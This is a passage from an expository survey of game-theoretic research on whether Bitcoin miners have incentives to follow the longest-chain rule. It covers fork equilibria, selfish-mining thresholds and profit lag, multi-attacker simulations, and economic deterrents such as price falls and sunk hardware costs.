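In the second game, a miner must announce immediately that it has found a block, but it can hold back the block itself so that nobody else can build on it. Compliance is an equilibrium if no miner has more than 30.8% of the mining power, a root of α³ − 6α² + 5α − 1. The critical case is a lead of exactly one block, because if the deviator holds its block back and the rivals find the next one, the two sides are level and the deviator may lose its block. With a lead of two or more, holding back is safe until the rivals come within one. Kiayias and colleagues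 prove that, up to 30.8%, the risk at a lead of one is too great, so the deviator releases its first block and never builds up a lead of unreleased blocks. The true threshold may be somewhat higher, since 30.8% is a lower bound.

Kiayias and colleagues say that this second game has no counterpart in practice, since real miners don't announce blocks they are hiding. The announcements hardly matter for testing compliance, though, because compliant miners ignore them. The treatment of ties matters more, because withholding is riskier when rivals keep to their own branch in a tie. This is why the threshold here is higher than the 25% for hidden withholding with random tie-breaking.

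These thresholds concern only whether compliance is an equilibrium. Kiayias and colleagues do not determine which equilibria replace it when some miner is too large.

### Equilibria with forks

Biais and colleagues study the other equilibria in a stochastic game, which moves between states partly by chance. Each of the *M* miners finds blocks at random times, at an average rate θ. Each must also sell all its coins and leave at a random time, which arrives at rate λ, and a new miner then takes its place. A miner can therefore expect to find θ/λ blocks before it sells. Miners see every block immediately and choose only which one to build on.

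A block is worth G(*K*), where *K* is the number of miners working on its chain when the owner sells. A chain with one miner or none is worthless, and splitting the miners between two chains never raises the combined value of their coins. The difficulty stays constant, and miners care about the total value of their blocks, not their share.

The solution concept is Markov perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium. A strategy may depend only on the current state and must be a best response in every state, including states that arise only after someone has deviated. The state consists of the tree of blocks and a random number that everyone can see. Economists call such a number a sunspot because it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and matters only if people expect others to react to it.

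In one equilibrium, all miners stay on a single chain, so there are no forks and each block is worth G(*M*), the most it can be. A block anywhere else would be worthless because only its finder would be working on it. A miner entering the game then expects to earn (θ/λ) · G(*M*), by the formula in an earlier version of *The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018).

Biais and colleagues present this as an equilibrium in which miners follow the longest-chain rule, and on the equilibrium path they do. But the strategy in the proof is to stay on the oldest chain whatever its length, as with *k* = 1 above, so the proof doesn't establish that the longest-chain rule itself is a best response once someone has created a longer fork. The model also has no threshold like those of Kiayias and colleagues, because a miner with 60% of the power that leaves the chain still counts as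 only one miner in G.

The sunspot makes other equilibria possible. Suppose every miner expects all the others to go back *f* blocks and start a new branch the first time the random number exceeds some high value. A miner who kept extending the old branch would earn nothing for its new blocks, so it goes back too, and the last *f* blocks are orphaned. Miners discard these valid blocks even though no message was late and no software failed. Unlike the monotonic strategies, this equilibrium produces a different outcome from compliance even when the game starts from the genesis block.

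A fork can also last. Because of the 100-block wait before miners can spend a reward, a miner usually holds coins whose value depends on the chain where it earned them. Biais and colleagues call this a vested interest. In their example there are five miners, and blocks have these values:

| Miners on the chain | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a block | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |

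Suppose that three miners move to a new branch and two stay on the old one. As an invented example, let each miner have 60 blocks in the stretch that the new branch leaves out, and expect to find 100 more before selling. If one of the two who stayed switches briefly, it is 100 times as likely to find a block next as to have to sell next. If it finds a block on the new branch, it gains an extra 0.6. If it has to sell, it loses 72, because with only one miner left on the old chain its 60 blocks there are worth nothing. The gain, weighted by 100, is 60, which is less than 72, so the miner stays on the old branch. If one of the three who left goes back, it loses 0.6 on each new block, again 60 when weighted, and raises the value of its old coins by only 36, so it stays on the new branch.

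The five miners in this example are identical, so which ones leave depends entirely on what each expects the others to do.

This equilibrium looks more fragile than the one with a single chain. If one of the two remaining miners moved to the new branch for good, it could expect 100 blocks worth 3 each, or 300, compared with 160 blocks worth 1.2 each, or 192, if it stayed. The strategies in the proof deter this with a threat. Once a miner has found too many blocks on the other branch (eleven, with these numbers), everyone ignores all blocks found since the fork. Carrying out the threat is in each miner's interest if the others do, so the equilibrium is valid. But it requires miners to coordinate on an elaborate punishment that no software implements.

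A delay can also start a fork, without any abstract signal. Biais and colleagues add a delay to the model, so that on one occasion one miner may not see a new block until someone has found the next. This can produce two branches of equal length, and miners can respond in at least two equilibria. In one, miners stay on their current branch until one branch pulls ahead, as Nakamoto proposed. In another, all miners move to the newer branch and orphan the older block.

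They also collected data on 935 forks that one Bitcoin node reported between March 2014 and December 2017. All but seven were one block long. This suggests that miners resolve accidental forks quickly, but it doesn't reveal which convention they use, since either one would end such a fork after one block. One of the longer forks, of six blocks in July 2015, happened because pools with about 40% of the mining power were building on blocks without fully checking them.

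Software upgrades create the same problem, as in the earlier game with rules L and M. Biais and colleagues add that miners can end up running a version they all like less than the alternative, because a miner who switched alone would earn nothing.

### When the largest miner owns the chain

The equilibria with forks are worse for miners as a group than a single chain, because no miner earns more per block than it would without the fork and some earn less. Miners might therefore avoid them, but the standard game also has the equilibrium in which the largest miner ends up with the whole chain, and that miner would much prefer it to universal compliance.

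The proof by Mueller-Frank and colleagues works even if the largest miner is far short of a majority. In this equilibrium, each miner builds only on its own blocks, starting from the genesis block, and publishes them immediately. After *t* steps, miner *i*'s chain has about α_i · *t* blocks, so the largest miner's chain eventually becomes and stays the longest. The largest miner's payoff is 1, and everyone else's is 0.

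The largest miner cannot improve on a payoff of 1. A smaller miner cannot gain either, because nobody else will build on its blocks. If it added a block to the end of the largest miner's chain, the largest miner would continue from its own last block and, being faster, would outgrow the smaller miner's branch. With the mining shares of October 2026, Foundry USA would at first add about 39 blocks a day to its chain and AntPool about 30 to its own, but in the long run only Foundry's blocks would count.

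The proof doesn't cover an exact tie for largest miner, since the lead would then keep switching between the tied miners, but exact ties are unlikely. Otherwise, the result rules out strong incentive compatibility in the standard game, even if the definition requires only unique outcomes. In this equilibrium, Foundry gets all of the blocks instead of the 27% it would get if every miner followed the rules.

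If one miner has more than half the mining power, that miner earns a payoff of 1 in every equilibrium and the others earn 0. It can guarantee itself this payoff by building only on its own blocks, whatever the others do, and in an equilibrium no miner earns less than it could get by switching strategies.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues dismiss the equilibrium without a majority as unrealistic, partly because the other miners would leave. But giving miners the option to leave would not remove the equilibrium. Miners who earn nothing and pay for electricity would quit, and the largest miner would then own the chain with less competition than before. A miner who came back alone would not gain, because the largest miner would still ignore that miner's blocks.

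Their other reason, that bitcoin would probably lose its value, is more serious, because owning all of a worthless currency is worse than earning 27% of a valuable one. Under the payoffs of Biais and colleagues, a chain with a single miner is worth nothing. It would still be an equilibrium for every miner to work alone, since nobody would build on a miner's blocks if it moved to someone else's chain either. But every miner, including the largest, would earn nothing, so all of them would prefer to share a chain. Biais and colleagues mention a similar equilibrium in a version of their model where miners first decide how much computing power to buy. If each expects the others to buy none, nobody mines.

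The effect on bitcoin's value gives miners a good reason to want a single chain with many miners on it, but no reason to prefer a particular rule for choosing that chain. In these models, staying on the oldest branch would work just as well. The best explanation for the longest-chain rule is still the one Kroll and colleagues gave, that it came with the software and everyone expects everyone else to use it.

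Participants can also want a single chain and still fail to get one. Miners and developers agreed on one in March 2013 after talking for a few hours. Biais and colleagues doubt that talking works in general, and cite experiments in which communication did not reliably help people coordinate. Their main example is Ethereum in 2016, when it still used proof of work. After a hacker diverted money from a large investment fund on that blockchain, many participants wanted to undo the theft by rewriting the recent history, and hoped everyone would join them. Some refused on principle, and the chain split in two. In May 2018, the smaller branch, Ethereum Classic, still had about 3.5% as much computing power as the larger one.

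## The view that withholding blocks breaks the equilibrium

Compliance can be an equilibrium in models where miners learn of each new block as soon as someone finds it, but real miners can keep a block secret. In 2013 Eyal and Sirer showed that a miner who does this can end up with a larger share of the blocks than its share of the mining power, even when it has well under half of that power. Where that is possible, Bitcoin's rules fail even the weak definition of incentive compatibility.

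Withholding a block helps the deviator because it makes the other miners waste effort. They keep trying to extend a block that already has a successor, and if the secret branch wins, the blocks they found in the meantime earn nothing. But the deviator may also lose its hidden block in a race, when publishing it at once would have made it safe.

### Selfish mining, state by state

Selfish mining is a response to opponents who follow the protocol. The deviating miner works on its own newest block unless the public chain gets ahead. It chooses which blocks to publish based on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret branch is ahead of the public chain.

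When the deviator has no lead, all miners work on the same block. If another miner finds the next block, the deviator accepts it and nobody loses anything. If the deviator finds it, the deviator keeps it secret and has a lead of one.

When the deviator leads by one block, that block is at risk. If the deviator finds the next block, its lead grows to two. If another miner finds and publishes the next block, the lead is gone, and the deviator immediately publishes its withheld block, which creates a tie between two branches.

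The next block settles the tie. If the deviator finds it, both of the deviator's blocks enter the chain and the other side loses one. If another miner finds it on top of the deviator's block, each side gets one block into the chain and the rival block drops out. The deviator only ever loses a block when another miner finds the next block on top of the rival block, in which case the other side keeps two blocks.

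The deviator is safe once it leads by two or more blocks. It keeps building in secret and releases one block for each block the others find. Because it has less than half the mining power, the others eventually come within one block of it. It then publishes the rest of its branch, everyone switches to that branch, and the others lose every block they found since the fork.

Suppose the deviator has 30% of the power and γ is 1/2. The table below covers 10,000 rounds, each starting with all miners on the same block and lasting until they agree again. Once the deviator is two blocks ahead, miners find an average of 2.5 more blocks before its lead falls to one, with the deviator finding 0.75 and the others 1.75.

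| How the round goes | Rounds | Deviator's blocks kept | Deviator's blocks lost | Others' blocks kept | Others' blocks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others find the first block | 7,000 | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Tie, deviator finds the next block | 630 | 1,260 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
| Tie, others extend the deviator's block | 735 | 735 | 0 | 735 | 735 |
| Tie, others extend the rival block | 735 | 0 | 735 | 1,470 | 0 |
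| Deviator gets two ahead | 900 | 2,475 | 0 | 0 | 1,575 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,470 | 735 | 9,205 | 2,940 |

The deviator gets 4,470 of the 13,675 blocks in the chain, or 32.7%. It loses 14% of the blocks it finds, while the other miners lose 24% of theirs. If γ were 0, the deviator would lose every tie unless it found the next block itself. It would keep only 3,735 blocks, or 27.3% of the chain, and would do better by complying.

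### How much power it takes

Eyal and Sirer work out how often the system is in each state in the long run, and from that the deviator's share of the chain:

R(α, γ) = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] ÷ [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

Their simulation of 1,000 equally powerful miners, some of them pooled, matched the formula. It gives these shares:

| Mining power | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
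| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 27% | 22.5% | 28.0% | 33.4% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

The threshold is easiest to derive from the orphaned blocks. If the deviator accounts for less than α of the orphaned blocks, it must account for more than α of the blocks that survive. An average round orphans α(1 − α)²/(1 − 2α) blocks, of which α(1 − α)²(1 − γ) are the deviator's. Its share of the losses is therefore (1 − γ)(1 − 2α), which is 20% in the example above. Withholding pays if this is less than α, which rearranges to

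α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

The threshold is 1/3 if γ is 0, 1/4 if γ is 1/2, and 0 if γ is 1. It is much higher without secrecy, at about 41.8% in the first game of *Blockchain Mining Games*, where miners publish every block.

Whether any real pool is above the threshold depends on γ. At the October 2026 shares, Foundry USA (27%) would need a γ above 0.41, AntPool (21%) above 0.64, and ViaBTC (10%) above 0.875. Eyal and Sirer thought a determined pool could get γ close to 1 by running many non-mining nodes across the network. These nodes would receive a rival's block early but relay the pool's block instead.

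They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would set γ to 1/2 however well connected the deviator is. With 27% of the power, Foundry would still be above the threshold, but withholding would raise its share of revenue by only one percentage point.

### Better ways to withhold

Below these thresholds, some other deviation might still be profitable. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar therefore used a computer to search for the best strategy against compliant miners (*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, 2015).

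At γ = 0, the best reply lowers the threshold only slightly, from 33.3% to about 32.9%. Bahrani and Weinberg describe the lower threshold as tight, meaning no deviation is profitable below it. The gains above the threshold are also modest. A miner with 47.5% of the power gets 80.2% of the blocks with the best strategy found, compared with 78.3% from selfish mining.

A selfish miner abandons its branch as soon as the public chain is ahead, but the best strategies sometimes keep mining a branch that has fallen behind. In the solution for a miner with 35% of the power and γ = 0, a miner with one block gives up only when the others have three, and a miner with four blocks gives up only when the others have seven. Such a miner breaks both parts of the longest-chain rule, because it hides blocks and also works on a branch that it knows is shorter.

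This persistence weakens Eyal and Sirer's remedy, which has miners choose at random between branches of equal length. Under Bitcoin's usual rule, a deviator that catches up late gains no support, because the other miners stay with the block they received first. Under random choice, half of them switch to the deviator's branch. Sapirshtein and colleagues find that this makes catching up from behind attractive enough to lower the threshold from 25% to 23.2%.

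At γ = 1, a better strategy than selfish mining is to release each secret block only when a rival block appears at the same height. Every block the deviator finds then orphans one of the others' blocks, so the deviator's share of the chain is α/(1 − α). With 30% of the mining power, it gets 42.9% of the chain, compared with 38.1% from selfish mining.

Sapirshtein and colleagues also sketch a proof that the threshold falls to zero if messages take any time to travel. Delays cause accidental forks, and a miner could have nine blocks on a branch that is one block behind. If it complies, it loses all nine. If the fork is deep enough, a miner of any size expects to earn more by trying to find two more blocks in a row. Their bound implies that the fork must be roughly 1/α blocks deep, or about ten for a miner with 10% of the power. Almost all recorded forks are one block long, so such a miner would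 almost never be in this position. Strictly speaking, universal compliance is never an equilibrium when messages are delayed, but a small miner loses almost nothing by complying.

Sapirshtein and colleagues describe compliance below their threshold as a "strict, unique" equilibrium, which would make Bitcoin strongly incentive compatible in the model without delays. But their calculation can't establish uniqueness, because they work out only what one miner should do when all the others comply. There may be other equilibria in which several miners don't comply, and in the standard game, one of these gives the largest miner the whole chain. They may have meant that compliance is the only best response to compliance, which doesn't rule out other equilibria.

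### Coins per day and the difficulty adjustment

All of these results measure a miner's share of the chain. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018) object in *On profitability of selfish mining* that profit per day is what matters to a business, and that selfish mining at first reduces it.

They argue that machines running all day find the same number of blocks, and cost the same to run, whatever strategy the miner follows. A miner who complies already gets all those blocks into the chain, so no strategy can earn more per day until the difficulty changes. Before that, selfish mining earns less unless γ is 1, because the selfish miner loses some ties. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) likewise attributes the extra revenue to the difficulty adjustment.

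The invented example earlier had the same pattern of an early loss and a later gain. To see the size of the effect under selfish mining, suppose the miner with 30% of the power and γ = 1/2 starts withholding just after a difficulty adjustment. Miners have to find about 2,558 blocks to get 2,016 into the chain, so the first period lasts 17.8 days instead of 14. The difficulty then falls by about 21%, and the second period takes the usual two weeks even though the miner is still withholding.

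| | First period | Second period | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 17.8 | 14.0 | 31.8 |
| Blocks earned by withholding | 659 | 659 | 1,318 |
| Blocks compliance would earn in the same time | 767 | 605 | 1,372 |
| Difference | −108 | +54 | −54 |

After two periods the miner is still 54 blocks behind. It breaks even at the end of the third period, about 46 days after it started, and gains about 54 blocks in every period after that.

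Grunspan and Pérez-Marco do not dispute the thresholds. They prove that after the first adjustment, the deviator's income per day is its share of the chain times the normal rate of block rewards, and they arrive at the same condition on α and γ as Eyal and Sirer. What they add is the waiting time. If the first period takes δ times as long as usual, the expected time to break even is

14 days × R(δ − 1)/(R − α).

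With γ = 1/2, the wait is shortest, at 23.8 days, for a miner with about 43% of the power. A miner with 10% of the power and γ = 0.9 waits ten weeks, and one with 1% and γ = 0.99 waits almost two years. By the same formula, a pool with 27% of the power and γ = 1/2 would wait about 14 weeks. At the end of the first period it would be about 110 blocks behind, or about 345 bitcoin at the late-2026 reward.

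So the objection shows that withholding loses money at first and pays off only later. It doesn't show that universal compliance is an equilibrium of the standard game, where payoffs are long-run averages and a loss in the first few weeks doesn't affect them.

### Withholding every other period

Negy, Rizun and Sirer, in *Selfish Mining Re-Examined*, reply that a miner doesn't have to keep withholding to make a profit. Their strategy, intermittent selfish mining, is to withhold for one difficulty period and comply for the next. Withholding in the first period lowers the difficulty but loses the deviator some blocks. They call this shortfall "a loan rather than a loss" because the deviator recovers it in the second period, when the difficulty is still low and the deviator no longer loses any blocks.

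In the worked example, a miner has 10% of the mining power and γ = 0.9. It earns 205 blocks in 15.29 days while withholding, then 202 blocks in 12.82 days while complying. Over both periods it averages 14.47 blocks a day, compared with 14.40 for a miner who complies throughout.

The miner with 30% of the power does better. Its second period lasts only 11.0 days, because nobody's blocks go to waste, and it earns 605 blocks. After 28.8 days it has 1,264 blocks, 20 more than it would have earned by complying. If it had kept withholding, it would still be well behind at that point.

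The intermittent strategy needs more mining power to be profitable than continuous selfish mining does, because in the second period the deviator shares the benefit of the lower difficulty with everyone else. Negy and colleagues put the thresholds at 37% and 33%, respectively, for γ = 0. At γ = 1/2, a pool with 27% of the power would gain by withholding continuously but lose slightly by alternating, earning 38.7 blocks a day instead of the 38.9 it would earn by mining honestly.

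Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, answer that being ahead on one date is not enough. They define a strategy's profit lag as the time after which it stays ahead of compliance for good. An intermittent miner raises the difficulty each time it complies, so it must lose blocks again to lower the difficulty. In the example with 30% of the power, the miner gains a net 20 blocks over each pair of periods, but first loses 108 in each new round of withholding. It therefore keeps falling behind until the twelfth period, when it gets ahead for good after about 23 weeks. The miner with 10% of the power and γ = 0.9 gets ahead for good only after the thirteenth adjustment.

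Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they are timing different plans. The ten-week figure is right for a miner who withholds continuously. Negy and colleagues call it a mistake, but they calculate the result of stopping after one period. A miner who withholds once and then complies forever keeps its small gain, because it never again takes a loss to lower the difficulty.

A miner's best strategy therefore depends on how long it plans to stay. One that will leave before the next adjustment can only lose by withholding. One that will stay for about a month and is above the higher threshold can gain by withholding for one period and complying for the next. In the 30% example, however, it earns only 1.6% more than by complying. A miner that will stay for years does best to withhold continuously. Doger and Ulukus (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Incentive Attacks in BTC* by comparing revenue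 and costs. They find that intermittent strategies have negligible short-term benefits over ordinary selfish mining, which is more efficient in the long term.

A withholding miner with thin margins and little cash could also go bankrupt before the difficulty falls. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) includes electricity costs in a two-period example. The highest electricity price at which the withholding miner still makes a profit is about 65% higher in the second period, after the difficulty falls, than in the first. Even a miner who stays solvent may not recover the whole loss. In a 2025 campaign on the cryptocurrency Monero, lower difficulty made up only part of the shortfall, according to *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025).

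Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also doubt the assumption that total mining power stays constant, since lower difficulty should attract new miners. New miners are a problem mainly for the intermittent strategy. In its second period, every miner in the 30% example earns about 27% more per day than usual, which gives them good reason to switch on old machines. Under continuous withholding, compliant miners earn about 4% less than usual even after the difficulty has fallen, because so many of their blocks are orphaned. In general, compliant miners earn less than usual whenever withholding is profitable, so newcomers who intend to comply have no reason to join.

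### Counting orphaned blocks

If the profit comes from the difficulty adjustment, changing the adjustment might remove it. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose that miners report orphaned blocks and that the software include them in the calculation. With *n*′ orphaned blocks in a period, the new difficulty would be

old difficulty × (2,016 + *n*′) × 10 minutes ÷ time taken.

Withholding would then no longer lower the difficulty. The deviator would still lose some of its own blocks and never get anything back, so Grunspan and Pérez-Marco conclude that a miner would always earn at least as much by complying.

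Doger and Ulukus doubt this, because miners who make losses are free to leave. In the 30% example, the compliant miners would lose 24% of their blocks for as long as the withholding lasted, and the deviator only 14%. Some compliant miners would probably shut down. The difficulty would then fall because computing power had actually dropped, and the deviator would have a larger share of what remained. The proposal makes compliance a best response if everyone's mining power is fixed, but if miners can leave, a deviator with enough money might still profit by driving others out.

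Doger and Ulukus also describe a kind of withholding that has no profit lag for many pool sizes and levels of mining power. The deviating miner puts some of its machines to work in someone else's pool and withholds the complete solutions they find, while still collecting its share of the pool's income. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a miner earns money only from blocks it finds itself. Small pools are the most vulnerable. The standard game treats each pool as a single miner, so it can't represent this deviation.

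### When other miners respond

If one miner withholds blocks while the others comply, the result may not be an equilibrium either, because the others may now do better by deviating.

Eyal and Sirer expected other miners to join the deviator. Once a selfish pool is above the threshold, its income per unit of power rises with its size. At γ = 0, the members of a pool with 40% of the power earn 21% more than they would if everyone complied, and everyone else earns 14% less. Outsiders want to join and members want to let them in, so the pool grows until it has a majority and controls the chain. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco confirm both incentives, though they correct part of the proof. They also point out that miners could respond this way only if they knew about the withholding, in which case the network would very likely take countermeasures.

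The others could also start withholding. In *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios*, Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues (2026) simulated up to seven independent selfish miners of equal size, with everyone else complying and γ set to 1/2. Each simulation ran for 100,000 rounds, and they averaged five runs for each combination of settings. They looked for the least mining power at which each selfish miner got more than its share.

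| Selfish miners | Power each one needs | Their combined power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 42% |
| 3 | 19% | 57% |
| 5 | 14% | 70% |
| 7 | 11% | 77% |

These figures are within one percentage point of earlier simulations. Having more than one selfish miner makes two new outcomes possible. Two selfish miners can publish secret branches of equal length at the same time, and the compliant miners then split between them. Or one selfish miner can publish a branch that overtakes the public chain, only for another to publish a longer one and orphan it.

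The second of these makes withholding dangerous for the smaller of two unequal miners. Perešíni and colleagues recount earlier simulations in which a selfish miner lost heavily if its rival was larger and had at least 40% of the mining power. The thresholds in the table are for miners of equal size, so they don't apply directly to pools with 27%, 21% and 16% of the power.

The result for two miners still matters for incentive compatibility, because it shows that two miners can both gain by withholding when neither can gain by withholding alone. Suppose the two largest miners have 22% each and ties are random. Universal compliance is an equilibrium, because a miner withholding alone needs more than 23.2% to profit from even the best strategy. But if both withhold, each gets more than 22% of the chain.

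It is less clear whether they would continue. Perešíni and colleagues compare each selfish miner's income with its share of the power, but testing for an equilibrium means comparing that income with what the miner could earn by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. That amount can be higher or lower than the miner's share. If one of the two miners with 22% went back to complying, it would get about 22.3%, and withholding would become a losing strategy for the other. But next to a selfish miner with 30% of the power, a compliant miner with 20% gets only 19.2%, which makes withholding more attractive than the table suggests. The simulations also fix one strategy for all the selfish miners and leave out fees and accidental forks.

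These results do not establish which equilibrium would replace universal compliance once one miner began withholding its blocks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that the standard game has other equilibria, but not that miners would reach any of them after such a deviation.

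## The view that real-world profit keeps miners compliant

A miner that withholds blocks can earn more coins than a compliant one, but it pays for machines and electricity in ordinary money. If withholding lowers the price of bitcoin, the miner can lose money despite earning more coins. On this view, the share of blocks is the wrong payoff, and it can be an equilibrium for every miner to comply even where selfish mining would raise a miner's share.

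### Nakamoto's argument

Nakamoto applied this reasoning to the most dangerous case, an attacker with more computing power than everyone else combined. The attacker could use that power to steal back its own payments or to mine new coins. Nakamoto wrote in the white paper that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" than to undermine the system and "the validity of his own wealth".

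In an email to a cryptography mailing list, Nakamoto explained why the theft would bring in so little. The attacker can only take back money it spent itself, "like bouncing a check". It has to buy something, wait for the merchant to ship it, and then overpower the network. With that much computing power, it could instead mine more coins than everyone else combined.

Nakamoto's comparison of theft with mining is a reasonable argument against reversing payments, but it doesn't work against withholding blocks, which is a way to earn more coins. A majority miner that ignores everyone else's blocks collects all the rewards and can reverse payments too. Nakamoto's case against these deviations depends entirely on the claim that the attacker's coins would lose value.

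### What a deviation has to earn

Bonneau and colleagues developed that claim in 2015. They thought analyses that measure profit in coins could not explain why large pools had not attacked Bitcoin, and they gave three reasons why extra coins might not become extra money. Exchanges may be too thin to absorb a large sale at the current price. The price may fall once people notice the attack. And large miners have invested in machines that lose value if the price stays low. Bitcoin trades in far larger volumes now than it did in 2015, so thin markets are probably the least important of the three reasons today.

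The other two fit into a simple condition. Let S be the price of a coin and l the fraction by which the deviation lowers it. The miner would earn B coins by complying and already holds H. Deviating brings in G extra coins but reduces the value of its machines by K. The deviation pays if

(1 − l) · S · G > l · S · (B + H) + K.

The left side is the value of the extra coins at the lower price. The right side is the loss in value of everything the miner would have had anyway. If a machine can only mine bitcoin, its value comes from its future rewards, so K covers both the machine and those rewards, and adding them separately would count the same loss twice.

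Take the earlier miner with 30% of the power and γ = 1/2, and suppose it withholds for a year. Complying would earn it about 15,770 block rewards. Withholding earns about 1,240 more, even after the loss in the first difficulty period. Suppose also that the miner holds 10,000 bitcoin, which is worth 3,200 block rewards, and that its machines will run for another two years afterwards. If the price drops at the start and stays down, even a small fall cancels the gain:

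| What the miner counts | Price fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| Coins earned during the year | 7.3% |
| Those coins and the 10,000 it holds | 6.1% |
| All of these and two more years of rewards | 2.4% |

Selling coins quickly does not fully protect the miner from a fall in price, because the fall also reduces the value of its future rewards. Suppose the miner has no savings, sells every coin on the day it earns it, and escapes notice for the whole year. A price fall of 3.9% at the end of the year would still cost it more in future rewards than it had gained. As Bonneau and colleagues point out, a miner can avoid this loss only if someone will buy its future mining power at the old price.

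Nobody has a good model of how far the price would fall, because that depends on what other people come to believe. Bitcoin's price fell by a quarter in two hours during the March 2013 fork, but the payment system had visibly failed then, whereas payments still go through when a pool withholds blocks. The 2025 campaign on Monero provides some evidence about the effect of withholding.

Large miners seem to care about confidence in the currency. In mid-2014 the pool GHash.IO held more than half of Bitcoin's mining power for an extended period. Bonneau and colleagues report that it publicly promised to limit its size to avoid damaging confidence. This fits Nakamoto's argument, but it is weak evidence about withholding, because having a majority breaks no mining rule and everyone could see that GHash.IO had one. A pool's members can also leave, so GHash.IO may have been protecting its business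 as much as the price of bitcoin.

### Machines with no other use

The economist Eric Budish described in words in 2018 how miners' machines add to the cost of an attack. Garratt and van Oordt (2020), in *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, estimate how much they add. They first compare Bitcoin with Bitcoin Gold, which split from it in 2017 and chose a puzzle that people could mine with ordinary consumer hardware. In May 2018 someone with a majority of Bitcoin Gold's mining power reversed about $18 million of payments to exchanges. Nobody had done this to Bitcoin, whose miners use specialised chips that are nearly worthless for anything else.

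In their model, a machine costs F to buy and ε a year to run, and investors require a return of r. Miners keep adding machines until each one earns just enough to cover ε and the return on F. In the worked case F is $2,100, ε is $1,350 and r is 20%, so a machine takes in $1,770 a year. If the price of the coin falls by a fraction l, a machine with no other use is worth

[1,770 × (1 − l) − 1,350] ÷ 0.20,

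or nothing if this is negative. A 10% fall in the price takes 42% off the value of the machine, because its income drops and its electricity bill doesn't. A fall of about 24% makes it worthless.

Garratt and van Oordt then calculate how many coins a coalition with 51% of the mining power must spend twice for an attack to be profitable. The attack lasts about 100 blocks, or 17 hours, and each block earns 6.67 bitcoin.

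| Value of the machines in another use | Price falls 15% | Price falls 30% | Price falls 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase price | 60 | 146 | 510 |
| Half | 124,794 | 151,608 | 265,569 |
| None | 157,759 | 303,070 | 530,628 |

If the attackers can sell their machines for what they paid, they lose only on the rewards from those 17 hours. If they can't, they also lose years of future income, and the attack has to be roughly 500 to 2,600 times larger. The calculation is for attacks that reverse payments, but a withholding miner would suffer the same loss on its machines and have much less to gain.

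Their data suggest that Bitcoin miners are tied to their machines. When the price is setting new highs, a 1% rise goes with about 0.76% more mining power. Below the previous peak, a 1% change in price goes with a change of only about 0.09%, presumably because the machines are already in place and still worth running.

This protection is weakest after the price has dropped. If the price in the worked case has fallen by 20% since miners bought their machines, a machine is worth only $330, so its owner has little to lose. Mining power stays high after such a drop, which makes it a poor guide to the chain's safety. The figures are also for machines that never wear out, so they overstate what a miner with old machines could lose.

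Some attackers have almost nothing at stake in the currency they attack. Some own machines that may work equally well on a larger currency, whose price would hardly change if the smaller one collapsed. Others can rent computing power for a few hours instead of owning machines. The argument from hardware is therefore much stronger for Bitcoin than for most other proof-of-work currencies.

### A game between a designer and an attacker

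Garratt and van Oordt assume that a majority might attack and work out what the attack would cost. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, try to prove that a profit-seeking majority would not attack. Earlier security proofs had assumed that most of the mining power was honest.

Their method, rational protocol design, is a game with two moves. A designer chooses the protocol that honest miners run. An attacker sees the protocol and chooses how the miners under its control will behave. It can control any number of them, so this one player stands for any group of colluding pools. Its payoff is

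w · CR · E(blocks) − c · E(tries),

where w is the reward per block in coins, CR is the price of a coin, c is the cost of one try at the puzzle, and E means the expected number. A block counts only once it is permanently in the chain. The designer's payoff has the same form for the honest miners, with a penalty for forks that exceeds any possible gain.

They define three properties:

- A protocol has attack-payoff security if the attacker earns no more against it than against an ideal ledger that works exactly as specified.
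- It has strong attack-payoff security if the attacker's best response is to follow the mining rules. The attacker may still front-run, which means getting its own blocks delivered first and delaying everyone else's as much as the network allows.
- It is incentive compatible if, in addition, the designer does best by having the honest miners run it. The alternatives are other protocols that produce only valid blocks for the same network, and mining nothing is one of them.

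This is an equilibrium between two groups, so it isn't the same as the Nash equilibrium among individual miners in the standard game.

The main theorem is that Bitcoin has strong attack-payoff security when every block pays the same reward, however large the coalition is and whatever a coin is worth. Every mining attempt has the same chance of producing a block, and a coalition that publishes at once and front-runs gets all its blocks into the chain, so no other strategy gets more blocks from the same number of attempts. If mining loses money, the coalition does best by staying out.

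Incentive compatibility also requires mining to be profitable. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, so that finding a block costs c/p on average. If a block's reward is worth less than c/p, honest miners should stop, and the protocol is not incentive compatible. Badertscher and colleagues prove that it is incentive compatible if the reward is worth more than both

n · c/p and c/[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹],

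where n is the number of miners, each making one try per round. With ten miners, the first condition requires a block to be worth ten times what it costs to find. Competition makes that unlikely, since Kroll and colleagues expect spending on mining to rise until it equals the total reward. The conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, so the protocol could still be incentive compatible when profits are thinner.

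With transaction fees, the results hold if users always supply enough high-fee transactions to fill each block to a fixed maximum reward. Otherwise they can fail, and one has to fall back on assuming an honest majority.

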